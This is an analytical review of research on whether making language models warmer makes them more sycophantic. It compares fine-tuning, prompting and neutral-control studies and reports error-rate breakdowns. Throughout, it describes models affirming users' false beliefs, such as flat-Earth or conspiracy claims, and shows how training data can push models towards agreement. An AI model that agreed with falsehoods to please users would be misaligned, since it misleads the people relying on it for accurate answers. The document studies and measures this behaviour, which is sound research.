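# Is the link between warmth and sycophancy in language models intrinsic or a product of training?

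## What would it mean for warmth and sycophancy to be intrinsically linked?

Sycophancy in a language model means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth. Warmth is a manner of writing that comes across as friendly and caring. Many developers now train their chatbots to sound warm, and there is evidence that warmth can increase sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that five language models, once trained to write more warmly, agreed more often with users who were wrong.

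One explanation is that the link between warmth and sycophancy is intrinsic because people mix kindness with agreement, both in what they write and in what they reward, and any model that learns from people will inherit the mixture. Every increase in a chatbot's friendliness would then bring some pull towards agreement, and its developer would have to keep working against it. The other main explanation is that the link is an artifact of particular datasets, reward signals and training recipes, in which case different choices, such as better data, should remove it.

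### Warmth, sycophancy and the four possible replies

The technical sense of warmth comes from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology about how people judge each other. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) describes two dimensions of these judgments. Warmth is whether a person seems to have good or ill intent toward us, and competence is whether they seem able to act on that intent. People judge warmth first and give it more weight. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) found the same two dimensions in people's impressions of AI systems, across nine studies with 3,300 participants. Participants saw a system as warmer when its interests aligned with human ones. For a language model, then, warmth is the degree to which its wording leads users to infer friendliness, care and good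 intent.

Psychologists use "warmth" to mean more than a friendly tone. *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* divides it into sociability (friendly, likeable) and morality (honest, sincere). A flatterer is friendly but insincere, so a sycophant is not really warm by this definition. People also punish insincerity when they notice it, and according to Fiske and colleagues, one clear lapse can be enough to end the presumption that someone is warm. But warmth is a perception, and users who hold a false belief will have trouble noticing that a model's agreement with it is insincere. A sycophantic reply can therefore seem both friendly and sincere to the user it misleads.

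Definitions of sycophancy vary more. Ibrahim and colleagues define it narrowly, as output that affirms a user's stated belief whether or not it is correct. They test for it by asking the same question with and without a wrong belief attached ("I think the answer is London") and counting the extra errors. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions: the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the shift damages what the paper calls epistemic integrity, such as factual grounding, proper caveats and willingness to correct. In one of its examples, a user complains that an advisor is overreacting and that a paper's introduction is already clear enough for a top conference. A reply that calls the advisor too cautious and sees little need for revision is sycophantic, but one that praises the introduction's strengths and suggests another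 look before submission is not. On this view, warmth, politeness and empathy are never sycophancy by themselves. Praise is also different from agreement. As *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) points out, a model can flatter a user while disagreeing with them. It can also agree without flattery.

Most experiments on warmth concern sycophancy in the narrow sense, where the model affirms something false that the user has said. Suppose a user writes that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The model could give four kinds of reply.

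| | Corrects the belief | Agrees with the belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "That sounds like a hard stretch, and I'm glad you wrote. The Earth is round, though. Shall we go through how people worked that out?" | "That sounds like a hard stretch, and I'm glad you wrote. You're quite right about the Earth, it's flat." |
| **Cold** | "The Earth is not flat. It is roughly a sphere." | "Correct. The Earth is flat." |

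Both replies in the right-hand column are sycophantic, including the curt one. The cold correction gets the facts right but ignores the person, a fault that Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, call the paternalism trap. (In their version, the flat-Earth user has just been humiliated in front of peers.) The warm correction is easy enough to write, so warmth cannot *entail* sycophancy. The claim that the link is intrinsic must therefore be about tendencies, namely that a model pushed from the bottom row towards the top will also drift to the right.

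### Where a link could enter during training

In pretraining, a model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast corpus, most of it written by people. The resulting base model can continue a physics lecture or a quarrel between friends, but it is not yet an assistant.

Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses, followed by preference training. In the classic form of preference training, people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the assistant towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Often other language models write both responses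 in a pair. Developers can also change a finished model's manner without further training by using a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that precedes the conversation.

### Coupling is the effect of an intervention

The quantity at issue is the coupling between warmth and sycophancy: how much sycophancy changes when someone deliberately changes warmth and nothing else. If W₀ and S₀ are a model's warmth and sycophancy before the change, and W₁ and S₁ are the values after it, then

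coupling = (S₁ − S₀) / (W₁ − W₀).

Suppose a model affirms 20% of false beliefs at a warmth score of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 30% after training raises the score to 0.8. The coupling is the rise in sycophancy, 10 percentage points (pp), divided by the rise in warmth, 0.4, which gives 25 pp per unit of warmth. A coupling of zero would mean that the added warmth left sycophancy unchanged, and a negative coupling would mean that the warmer model affirmed fewer false beliefs. This ratio allows a fair comparison between a mild prompt and heavy fine-tuning, as long as both use the same warmth scale. It is useless when warmth hardly changes.

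A correlation across different models is much weaker evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues ran eight current models through simulated ten-turn conversations and separately scored sycophancy and whether the replies acknowledged the user's feelings accurately. Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy failure rate, 26.2%, and was also by far the coldest, failing on acknowledgement in 26.4% of the relevant scenarios while the other seven models stayed at or below 5.5%. Grok also differs from the others in its corpus, its raters and its whole training recipe, any of which could move both scores. The apparent link depends heavily on this one model, since GPT-6-Astra was about as resistant to sycophancy (27.4%) and failed on acknowledgement only 0.9% of the time.

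Pressure for accuracy can reduce warmth, but whether pressure for warmth reduces accuracy has to be measured separately. The same team gave all eight models a system prompt that put accuracy first. Sycophancy failures fell by 24.3 to 57.0 points, and failures to acknowledge feelings rose in every model, significantly in five. This doesn't establish that the two are coupled, because the prompt also set a neutral register and so acted on both at once. The register may not fully explain the result, though. In a smaller test on four models, an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of them worse at acknowledging feelings.

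### Four possible sources of the link

The link may simply come from overlapping definitions. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy broadly, as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. The breadth is justified because requests for personal advice often have no right answer to check against, yet a model can still flatter the person asking. They count emotional validation as one form of sycophancy, and found it in 76% of model responses to such requests and 22% of human ones. But validation is also part of warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues list "validating language" among the features that their warmth training increased. If measures of both traits count validation, a warmer model will automatically score as more sycophantic.

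Pulipaka and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They instructed one model to answer 50 prompts twice, once warmly and once coldly, reaching the same well-founded conclusion both times. The validation scorer from Cheng and colleagues' framework flagged 94% of the warm replies and 8% of the cold ones. Pulipaka and colleagues' own judge, which checks whether the conclusion follows the evidence, flagged 6% and 10%. The same replies therefore show a very strong link between warmth and sycophancy under the first measure and none under the second. In a companion test they held warmth fixed and varied the conclusion, and the validation scorer flagged every well-founded reply and 96% of the flattering ones. Because the replies were written to instruction and one of the two scorers is the team's own, the result concerns scoring and not how models behave without such instructions. It is still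 a strong reason to keep validation out of the sycophancy measure. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* took the same precaution in a neighbouring field, dropping the item "trustworthy" from a standard warmth questionnaire because the study also measured trust.

Warmth and sycophancy may still be linked even when they are clearly defined. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire developed over four studies, raises the worry that the qualities that make an AI feel warm and understanding also make it sycophantic. If so, the cause must lie in what the models learn from.

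The earliest possible source of the link is the human text that models train on. People who want to seem kind soften hard truths and tell white lies, and Ibrahim and colleagues conjecture that warm wording and accommodating behaviour therefore occur together in that text. A base model learns which kinds of sentences tend to appear together. If friendly passages contain fewer flat contradictions than unfriendly ones, training that makes friendly wording more likely will also make contradiction less likely, even if nobody intends it. On this account, the link should exist before assistant training begins.

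Human raters could strengthen the link between warmth and sycophancy, or create it on their own. If they rate pleasant, agreeable answers above correct but unwelcome ones, preference training will teach the model to please. Cheng and colleagues found that existing preference datasets reward socially sycophantic behaviour, but their definition is broad, so it is unclear how much of that behaviour is false agreement and how much is sympathy.

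Raters are awkward to classify because they fall on both sides of the dispute. A general human liking for agreement, if there is one, is a fact about people, and every developer who asks people for ratings will run into it. How much that liking counts is a choice. Imagine a developer who trains on a total reward of

R = P + λA,

where P is the predicted human preference, A is a score for accuracy, and λ is a weight. People's tastes determine P. The developer sets λ, and also decides who does the rating and whether they have to check the facts first. With λ at zero the liking for agreement meets no resistance, while a large λ can outweigh it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a remedy of this type, training that rewards warmth and accuracy jointly, and Li and colleagues want developers to give user satisfaction less weight where it conflicts with needed correction. A finding that raters enjoy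 agreement thus supports the intrinsic explanation only in part. It establishes the pressure and leaves open whether a model must give in to it.

The last candidate is the developer's training recipe, whose effects can be large and hard to see. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often an open 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, abandoned a correct answer to a factual question when the user pushed back. The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after DPO, even though the DPO data contained no overt examples of caving in. Much of the rise came from which models wrote the responses. In one half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the chosen responses and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the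 tiny one. Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the tiny model's responses were preferred, the rate dropped to 0.6%.

With the same prompts and the same responses, sycophancy still differed nearly sixtyfold, which clearly shows that a training recipe can govern sycophancy without anyone intending it. The result does not give a value for the coupling between warmth and sycophancy, because the experiment measured agreement and was not designed to vary warmth. But it shows that a dataset that looks harmless line by line can still push a model strongly towards agreement, and a dataset of warm responses could do the same for reasons unrelated to warmth.

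### What each explanation predicts

If the link is intrinsic, making a model warmer should make it more sycophantic in nearly every case, though the size of the effect might vary. This should hold under fine-tuning, preference training and prompting, in models from different companies, and with warm examples from many different sources. If the link is an artifact of training, the effect should depend on the data. Sycophancy would rise with one set of warm examples, barely change with another, and might fall where the examples include a lot of friendly disagreement. Experiments that change the data or the reward while raising warmth by the same amount are therefore more informative than repeating one recipe on many models, since any quirk of the recipe could affect every result.

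A middle position is that the link is a default which training can remove. On this view, human writing and human ratings push a model towards agreeable warmth unless training counteracts them. Ibrahim and colleagues are close to this view. They write that warmth and accuracy "may not be independent by default", and they do not claim that every way of making a model warm will have the same effect.

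In a small illustration that used prompting instead of training, Pulipaka and colleagues gave four models a system prompt that asked for both firm judgement and proportionate warmth. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failure rate fell from 64.4% to 24.9% and GPT-6-Astra's from 27.4% to 8.2%, while none of the four models became worse at acknowledging feelings. The prompt removed most of the apparent trade-off between warmth and avoiding sycophancy, but not all of it, because a prompt that asked only for accuracy still reached sycophancy rates 5 to 18 points lower. The team had also tuned the combined prompt by hand against its own scoring rules, which probably inflated the improvement.

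The middle position and the artifact explanation both allow for a model that is warm and honest. They differ over what happens when developers train models without considering how warmth and sycophancy are linked. If the two traits rose together in some of these models and moved in opposite directions about equally often in others, there would be no default link. If they consistently rose together across unrelated datasets, something in the human material would have to be causing the pattern. A single warm model that reliably corrects its users would refute the strongest intrinsic claim, that no training can separate the two, but it would not rule out a default link.

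## Does training a model to be warmer make it more sycophantic?

In the main experiment on this question, training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues (*Nature*, April 2026) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer and found that their average error rates rose. Most of the extra errors had nothing to do with agreeing with the user, because the warm models also did worse when the user had expressed no opinion. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than the originals', but only about 3 of those points are sycophancy in the strict sense.

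### How the team made the models warmer

The team started from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by users. They filtered out unsafe material, sorted the rest by type of request (factual, creative, technical and so on) and sampled equally from each type, so the models would not learn to be warm in only one kind of task. This gave 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 model responses. GPT-4o then rewrote every response in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts unchanged.

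The team prompted GPT-4o to rewrite messages so that they sounded "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend", with empathy, reassurance, informal language, an inclusive "we", and acknowledgement and validation of the user's feelings. They did not tell it to agree with false claims, so where an original response corrected the user, the warm version should have done so too. The team checked 50 rewritten messages against the originals, just over 1% of the set, so GPT-4o could have softened some corrections without anyone noticing.

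The five models were Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o, all from 2024. They were finished assistants and not base models, so each had already been through its developer's own training. To track warmth, the team used an automatic score called SocioT Warmth. It relies on GPT-2, a small early language model, to estimate how likely a text x is after a phrase like "My friend said" and after one like "The stranger said":

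warmth(x) = log P(x | warm speaker) − log P(x | cold speaker).

The warm speakers are a friend, a lover, a mentor and an idol, and the cold ones are a stranger, an enemy, an examiner and a dictator. Warmth rose steeply during the first two epochs (complete passes through the training data) and then levelled off, so the team used the two-epoch versions as their warm models. Human raters also found these warmer than the originals. One possible weakness is that a text could score higher on warmth partly by being agreeable, because friends probably agree with people more often than examiners do.

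### How they tested for errors

Each model answered 1,625 questions from four sets: 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions), and 125 from MASK (conspiracy theories and other disinformation). The team reworded the medical questions so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative.

They then varied the message by adding a personal context, a false belief, or both. In the personal contexts, the user was sad, angry or happy; felt close to the model, deferred to it or treated it as a subordinate; or said that the stakes were high or low. With nine contexts (counting none at all) and a belief either present or absent, each question set had 18 conditions, and there were nearly 440,000 responses in total.

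GPT-4o marked the responses and was told to count one as correct if any part of it contained the right answer. It agreed with one human marker 90% of the time and with another 86% of the time. A marking error rate of 10–14% is larger than some of the effects below, but it would distort the comparison only if GPT-4o misjudged warm responses more often than ordinary ones.

### Average errors rose by 7 to 12 points

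Warm fine-tuning raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points (pp) on questions with no added context or belief. The increase was 8.6 pp on MedQA, 8.4 pp on TruthfulQA, 5.4 pp on disinformation and 4.9 pp on TriviaQA. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks, and the relative increase averaged 60%. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 pp when the user expressed sadness and 11 pp when the user stated a false belief. It was 12.1 pp when the message contained both an emotion and a false belief, compared with 6.8 pp when it contained neither.

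The 6.8 figure is a plain average, and the 7.43 figure for the same condition comes from a regression that controls for the model and the question set.

None of these averages is much above 12 percentage points, so the range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract fits only the worse cases. Splitting the results by model, context and whether the user states a false belief gives 90 comparisons, and the gap reaches 10 points in about a third of them. Nearly all of those involve Mistral-Small or Qwen-32b. The largest gap, 27.5 points, is for Qwen-32b answering a sad user who states a false belief. GPT-4o's gaps are mostly between 2 and 8 points.

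The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), made the range harder to interpret by reporting percentage points as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, that is an increase of 10 percentage points but 50% more mistakes. *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic makes them less factually* (Dolan, 2026) called 10 to 30 points the "overall increase" and then listed the four question sets, although the increase was below 10 points on each.

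Warm models are also widely reported to be about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs. This figure may be the 11-point gap roughly restated in relative terms. The original models got about 24% of questions wrong when the user stated a false belief, so an 11-point rise is an increase of about 45%. If the 40% figure comes from that gap, it is not a separate finding and, like the gap, it includes errors that are not sycophantic.

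### About a third of the gap is sycophancy

A model that would get a question wrong anyway is not being sycophantic when it gets it wrong for a user who shares the mistake. The design deals with this by asking every question both ways. The sycophancy effect of warmth training is the extra harm that a false belief does to a warm model:

sycophancy effect = (gap with a false belief) − (gap without one),

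where "gap" is the warm model's error rate minus the original's. Across all contexts, the gap was 7.6 pp when users stated no belief and 11.0 pp when they stated a false one. The difference is 3.4 pp, or a little under a third of the 11 points. In the coupling ratio from the previous section, the change in sycophancy, S₁ − S₀, is therefore 3.4 and not 11.

Averages over the five models show where the errors come from. (The gaps are calculated before rounding.)

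| The user's message adds | Original models' errors | Warm models' errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.7% | 25.4% | 6.8 pp |
| A false belief | 23.5% | 32.1% | 8.6 pp |
| An emotion | 19.5% | 27.9% | 8.5 pp |
| Both | 24.3% | 36.4% | 12.1 pp |

When the user expressed a false belief, the original models' accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points, whether or not the user also expressed an emotion. The warm models' accuracy fell by 6.7 points without an emotion and 8.5 points with one. The sycophancy effect, meaning the extra drop in the warm models, is therefore 1.8 points when the user shows no emotion and 3.6 points when the user does.

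These numbers look small partly because the warm models had fewer correct answers to lose. When the user stated a false belief, the original models lost about 6% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. The warm models lost 9%, or 12% if the user was also emotional. By that measure, warmth training made the models 1.5 to 2 times as likely to lose a correct answer when the user stated a false belief, which is a serious change even though it accounts for a minority of the errors.

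The effect also varied a lot between models. Averaged over all contexts, it was positive in all five, from 1.3 percentage points in Llama-70b to 6.4 in Qwen-32b. When the message had no personal context, it disappeared in Llama-70b and Mistral-Small. If the link is intrinsic, the effect should nearly always go in the same direction. It did here on average, but only five models were tested, all trained on the same warm examples.

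The strict measure may miss some sycophancy, because a question can suggest a falsehood without the user asserting it. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, while a warm one might answer that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". This counts as general inaccuracy because the user has stated no belief, although the model may well be agreeing with what the question implies. TruthfulQA and the disinformation set contain many such questions. They can't account for all the general inaccuracy, though, because errors rose most on MedQA, where the user describes a case and usually offers no answer to agree with.

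The press release blurs the same distinction. In it, Rocher and colleagues present two examples as cases where the warm model agreed with the user's false claim. In one, the user claims that Hitler escaped to Argentina. In the other, the warm model says that opinions differ on whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic, which is a bad answer but doesn't agree with a false claim, because the user had only asked a question.

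### What happened when users were sad

The 11.9-point gap in the sadness result comes from messages in which the user stated no belief, so the warm models gave sad users more wrong answers even when there was no mistake to affirm. This is a reason to doubt that the models were softening the truth, as people often do for someone who is upset.

The pattern also varied across models. Sadness widened the gap in both Llama models and in Qwen-32b, where it grew from 9.7 to 20.8 points. But the gap narrowed in GPT-4o, from 4.1 to 2.3 points, and in Mistral-Small, from 15.1 to 9.2.

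The other contexts don't fit the human analogy very well either. The team chose contexts that research suggests can make people put harmony ahead of honesty. If the warm models had learned how people treat their friends, they should have given less accurate answers to users who expressed closeness. But closeness made no significant difference to the gap, nor did anger or happiness, and deference reduced it to 5.24 points. The link could still be intrinsic, since a model could pick up a rough association between comforting language and vague answers without learning the finer rules of tact. But the results give little support to the more specific idea that warm models reproduce human social behaviour.

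### Could the training have damaged the models in some other way?

Fine-tuning can make a model worse for reasons unrelated to tone, so the team ran four follow-up tests. They first checked general ability, and the warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Llama-8b was the main exception, falling from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. GPT-4o also fell by about 2 points. On AdvBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, the warm and original models refused at similar rates.

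A general loss of knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the higher error rates in most of the models. Mistral-Small scored 70.5% on MMLU both before and after warmth training, yet its error rate on the main questions rose by 15 points. But MMLU is multiple choice, and choosing from a list of answers is different from writing a conversational reply. Training on chat transcripts, whatever their tone, could make a model worse at using its knowledge in conversation without lowering its MMLU score.

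The team next tested whether response length explained the effect. Warm responses were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and a shorter response has fewer chances to include the right answer. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 0.32 pp fewer errors, so the 143-character difference should explain slightly under half a point. When the team controlled for length, the effect of warmth training fell by only about that much, from 7.43 to 6.99 pp.

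Refusals could also have skewed the comparison a little, because the team left them out of the count except on the disinformation questions. The two original Llama models refused about 5% of the medical prompts and their warm versions refused fewer than 1%, so the warm versions answered some questions that the originals had avoided. Even if they got all of those wrong, it would add only two or three points to their error rate on the medical questions.

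### The cold models show that the direction of the change matters

In the third follow-up, the team tested whether fine-tuning on these conversations was harmful regardless of tone. They trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the responses rewritten in a cold style. The cold models mostly did not deteriorate as the warm ones had. Their error rates ranged from 3 pp above the originals to 13 pp below, and Llama-70b showed the clearest improvement. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

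The test is stronger because GPT-4o produced the cold responses by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the first rewriting had dropped or garbled any facts, the cold responses would generally have the same errors, so those errors could not easily explain why only the warm models got worse.

Ibrahim and colleagues reasonably conclude that warmth-related changes "probably" drive the loss of accuracy, but they go too far in saying that the comparison rules out the training process and the data as causes. As they acknowledge, the two sets of responses differ in more than warmth. The cold prompt asked for concise, direct messages focused on information. Training a model on such messages might improve its accuracy for reasons that have little to do with being unfriendly, and might also hide some harm from the fine-tuning itself. Llama-70b's improvement suggests that something like this happened,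 since a control that only removed warmth from an already neutral assistant would probably not cut its errors by several points.

The experiment measures the effect of one particular kind of warmth, because the warm style used in training included validating language. A model trained on thousands of replies that validate feelings may generalize to validating beliefs, and a warm style based on humour, patience or curiosity might not teach it that. This problem is separate from the overlapping definitions in the previous section. The outcome here is factual error, so a model doesn't score as sycophantic for saying that it understands how someone feels.

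The comparison between warm and cold versions is weaker for GPT-4o than for the two open models. The team trained both versions of each open model with identical settings. For GPT-4o, which they had to train through OpenAI's service, they set the learning-rate multiplier to 0.25 for the warm version and 0.1 for the cold one, because cold training was prone to sudden drops and instability. Each training step could therefore move the warm version further from the original model, so some of the difference between the two versions may come from how much each was changed rather than from whether it was trained to be warm or cold.

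A more direct control would fine-tune the models in the same way on the same conversations, but with the original responses, so that the tone does not change. The *Nature* study does not include this control, but Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) later ran it in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*.

### A warm prompt causes sycophancy with less general error

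In the last follow-up, the team used a system prompt instead of training to make the original Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o warmer. The prompt contained essentially the same description of warmth that had guided the rewriting. They report smaller and less consistent effects than with fine-tuning, but accuracy still fell by as much as 14 percentage points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b when users stated false beliefs.

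Separating sycophancy from general error makes this test much more informative. The table does this for Llama-70b and Qwen-32b under all three treatments, averaging over the personal contexts. "General error" is the change in the error rate when the user states no belief, and "sycophancy effect" is the further change when the user states a false belief.

| Treatment | Llama-70b: general error | Llama-70b: sycophancy effect | Qwen-32b: general error | Qwen-32b: sycophancy effect |
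|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm fine-tuning | +5.7 pp | +1.3 pp | +10.8 pp | +6.4 pp |
| Warm system prompt | −2.3 pp | +2.7 pp | +3.2 pp | +6.3 pp |
| Cold fine-tuning | −5.6 pp | −0.8 pp | +0.5 pp | −0.2 pp |

The warm prompt made Llama-70b more accurate on questions without a stated belief, but more easily swayed by a false one. In Qwen-32b, it caused less than a third of the general error that fine-tuning did, but almost exactly the same sycophancy effect. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so damage from fine-tuning can't explain the sycophancy it causes. These results are probably the study's best evidence that warmth and sycophancy are coupled in these models. They also suggest that much of the general inaccuracy comes separately from the fine-tuning.

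Cold fine-tuning barely changed the sycophancy effect in either model. If the link worked equally in both directions, colder models should have become noticeably harder to sway. Warmth may increase sycophancy without coldness reducing it. The original assistants may also have been fairly neutral already, so cold training had little warmth to remove.

The comparison covers only two models, and differences of a point or less may be noise. The prompt also tells the model to act like the user's closest and most supportive friend, and a model could take "supportive" to mean siding with the user. A prompt that described warmth differently might have a different result. In the test by Pulipaka and colleagues described earlier, prompting models to combine warmth with firm judgement reduced sycophancy.

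### Two conjectures about the cause

Ibrahim and colleagues conjecture that models learn the trade-off either from human text or from raters who reward warmth over correctness. They suggest that, in either case, fine-tuning can then amplify it.

The experiment cannot distinguish between these two possibilities. Every model in it had already learned from human text and gone through its developer's later training, so both influences could have been present before the experiment began. The experiment also cannot rule out a third possibility, that the link comes from the warm examples themselves. GPT-4o wrote all of them from a single prompt, and something in them besides their tone may encourage agreement. Experiments by Blank and colleagues showed that training data can increase sycophancy without containing any obvious instances of it.

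The paper argues that its results reflect a genuine trade-off and not a quirk of one implementation, because the pattern appeared with both fine-tuning and prompting and in models of very different sizes, though it allows that other methods may behave differently. But these tests were not fully independent, since all five models trained on the same rewritten conversations and the system prompt used much the same definition of warmth. If that definition is what makes the models agree with users more, applying it to more models will keep producing the same result.

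Their suggestions for reducing the problem imply that it may be avoidable. They propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They also propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, but leave open whether this would preserve both qualities. In her interview with Dolan, Ibrahim rejected the conclusion that "warmth is bad". She said that a warmer answer isn't necessarily more accurate, and that developers should approach personality training more deliberately.

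## Does the effect survive a control trained on the same data in a neutral tone?

The effect on general accuracy mostly does not survive this control, at least in small models. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the same conversations in a neutral tone and in a warm one, and the neutral versions lost about as much accuracy as the warm ones. It is still unclear whether warmth adds sycophancy, because their sycophancy test had almost no room to show a drop.

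The paper responds to the preprint of the *Nature* study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), which argued that its cold models ruled out the training process and the data as causes. Shi and colleagues think this argument is incomplete without a neutral control, because fine-tuning can harm a model through distribution shift, a mismatch between the fine-tuning data and the test tasks. ShareGPT conversations often run over several turns, while most of the tests are single questions with short answers.

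### Three versions of the same conversations

The team rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset using the earlier procedure, but with 15,870 conversations instead of 1,617. The neutral version keeps ChatGPT's original responses. For the warm version, a language model rewrote every response using the earlier study's warmth prompt. In the adaptive version, the tone depends on the request. It is direct for facts, math and code, firm when correcting a user's mistake, professional for medical, legal or safety questions, and warm only for emotional ones.

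They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model on each version with identical settings. All three models had already been trained as assistants and have about 8 billion parameters. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B, so the three are not fully independent. They then tested the models on 11 benchmarks with 6,716 questions, covering math, logic, code, facts, medicine, safety, honesty, sycophancy and empathy.

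The warm training worked. On CounselBench, a set of mental-health questions, GPT-4o grades the empathy of each response from 1 to 5. The warm models scored between 4.0 and 4.5, and the neutral ones between 3.0 and 3.3.

### Accuracy fell as much without the warmth

Both studies used TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. The table shows how far accuracy on each fell below that of the original models, averaged over the models in each study.

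| Training | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues: neutral | −7.0 pp | −7.0 pp | −5.0 pp | −6.3 pp |
| Shi and colleagues: warm | −5.7 pp | −6.7 pp | −5.3 pp | −5.9 pp |
| Shi and colleagues: adaptive | −5.0 pp | −8.0 pp | −4.3 pp | −5.8 pp |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: warm | −8.4 pp | −4.9 pp | −8.6 pp | −7.3 pp |

Neutral training alone produced a loss nearly as large as the one that Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth. Results on the other benchmarks were similar. Excluding the empathy test, the warm model scored higher than its neutral counterpart in 16 of 30 comparisons, lower in 11 and the same in three. Some of the largest losses were in neutral models. On the school math problems in GSM8K, the neutral DeepSeek model fell from 82% to 55%, and the warm version fell to 59%.

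This fits the earlier finding that a warm system prompt caused much less general error than warm fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on ShareGPT probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

Warmth had little chance to do harm in these tests, though. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA and required an exact match on TriviaQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers. A model that only has to pick a letter has little opportunity to soften a correction. The models also seem to have answered under a system prompt that prohibited emotional language and supportive comments, since the original Llama's scores match its scores under that prompt on ten of the eleven benchmarks.

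### Why didn't the cold models get worse?

The results for the cold models in the *Nature* study are hard to reconcile with those for the neutral models. The cold models were also trained on ShareGPT conversations, but they mostly kept their accuracy. If a mismatch between ShareGPT and the tests were enough to cause the losses, the cold models should have lost accuracy too. Shi and colleagues do not discuss this.

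One possible reason is who wrote the responses. The neutral version contains what ChatGPT told its users in 2023 or earlier, whereas GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold responses for the *Nature* study. A model that learns to imitate older and weaker responses may become weaker itself. The same problem affects the comparison between the neutral and warm versions, because they differ in their writer as well as their tone. (The paper names GPT-4o as the writer only for its second dataset, but it probably did this rewriting too.) The difference between them is therefore

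warm − neutral = effect of warmth + effect of rewriting.

If the rewriting improved the responses, it could cancel out a real cost of warmth.

The adaptive version offers a rough check on whether newer text protected the models. A language model rewrote those responses as well, but made only some of them warm. If newer text helped, the adaptive version should have declined less than the neutral one. On the three shared tests it lost 5.8 points on average, almost as many as the neutral version's 6.3. So the age of the responses is unlikely to be the main reason the neutral models got worse and the cold ones didn't.

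Model size is a more likely explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, which are all at least four times as large as the models in the new study. The only model in both studies is Llama-8b. It had no cold version, and it was the one model whose score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell clearly after warm training. This kind of fine-tuning may harm small models more.

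Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily than the *Nature* study did. Both teams used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. Shi and colleagues used twice the rank, a measure of how much the added weights can change, and twice the learning rate. With 15,870 conversations in batches of 32, each of their models received about 500 updates. The open warm models in the *Nature* study received about 200, if each conversation counts as one training example. Heavier training on the same kind of text would move a model further from its original state.

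These differences mean that the neutral result may not carry over to larger models. Qwen-32b had the largest warmth effects in the *Nature* study, but its cold version stayed close to the original. Distribution shift could plausibly explain the results in three small models, but it is a much less convincing explanation for Qwen-32b. Training a neutral version of Qwen-32b would help test this, because the concise style of the cold responses could have hidden some harm from the fine-tuning.

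### The sycophancy scores were already near zero

To measure sycophancy, Shi and colleagues used 900 multiple-choice questions from an older public test. Each begins with a profile of a user who has stated a view on politics, philosophy or language-technology research, and then asks the model for its own answer. An answer that matches the user's view counts as sycophantic. The score is the share of answers that don't match, so a higher score means less sycophancy.

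| Model | Original | Neutral | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 4.3% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.9% |

(The paper's own table multiplies these rates by ten, so Llama's 3.7% appears there as 0.37 and is easy to misread as 37%.)

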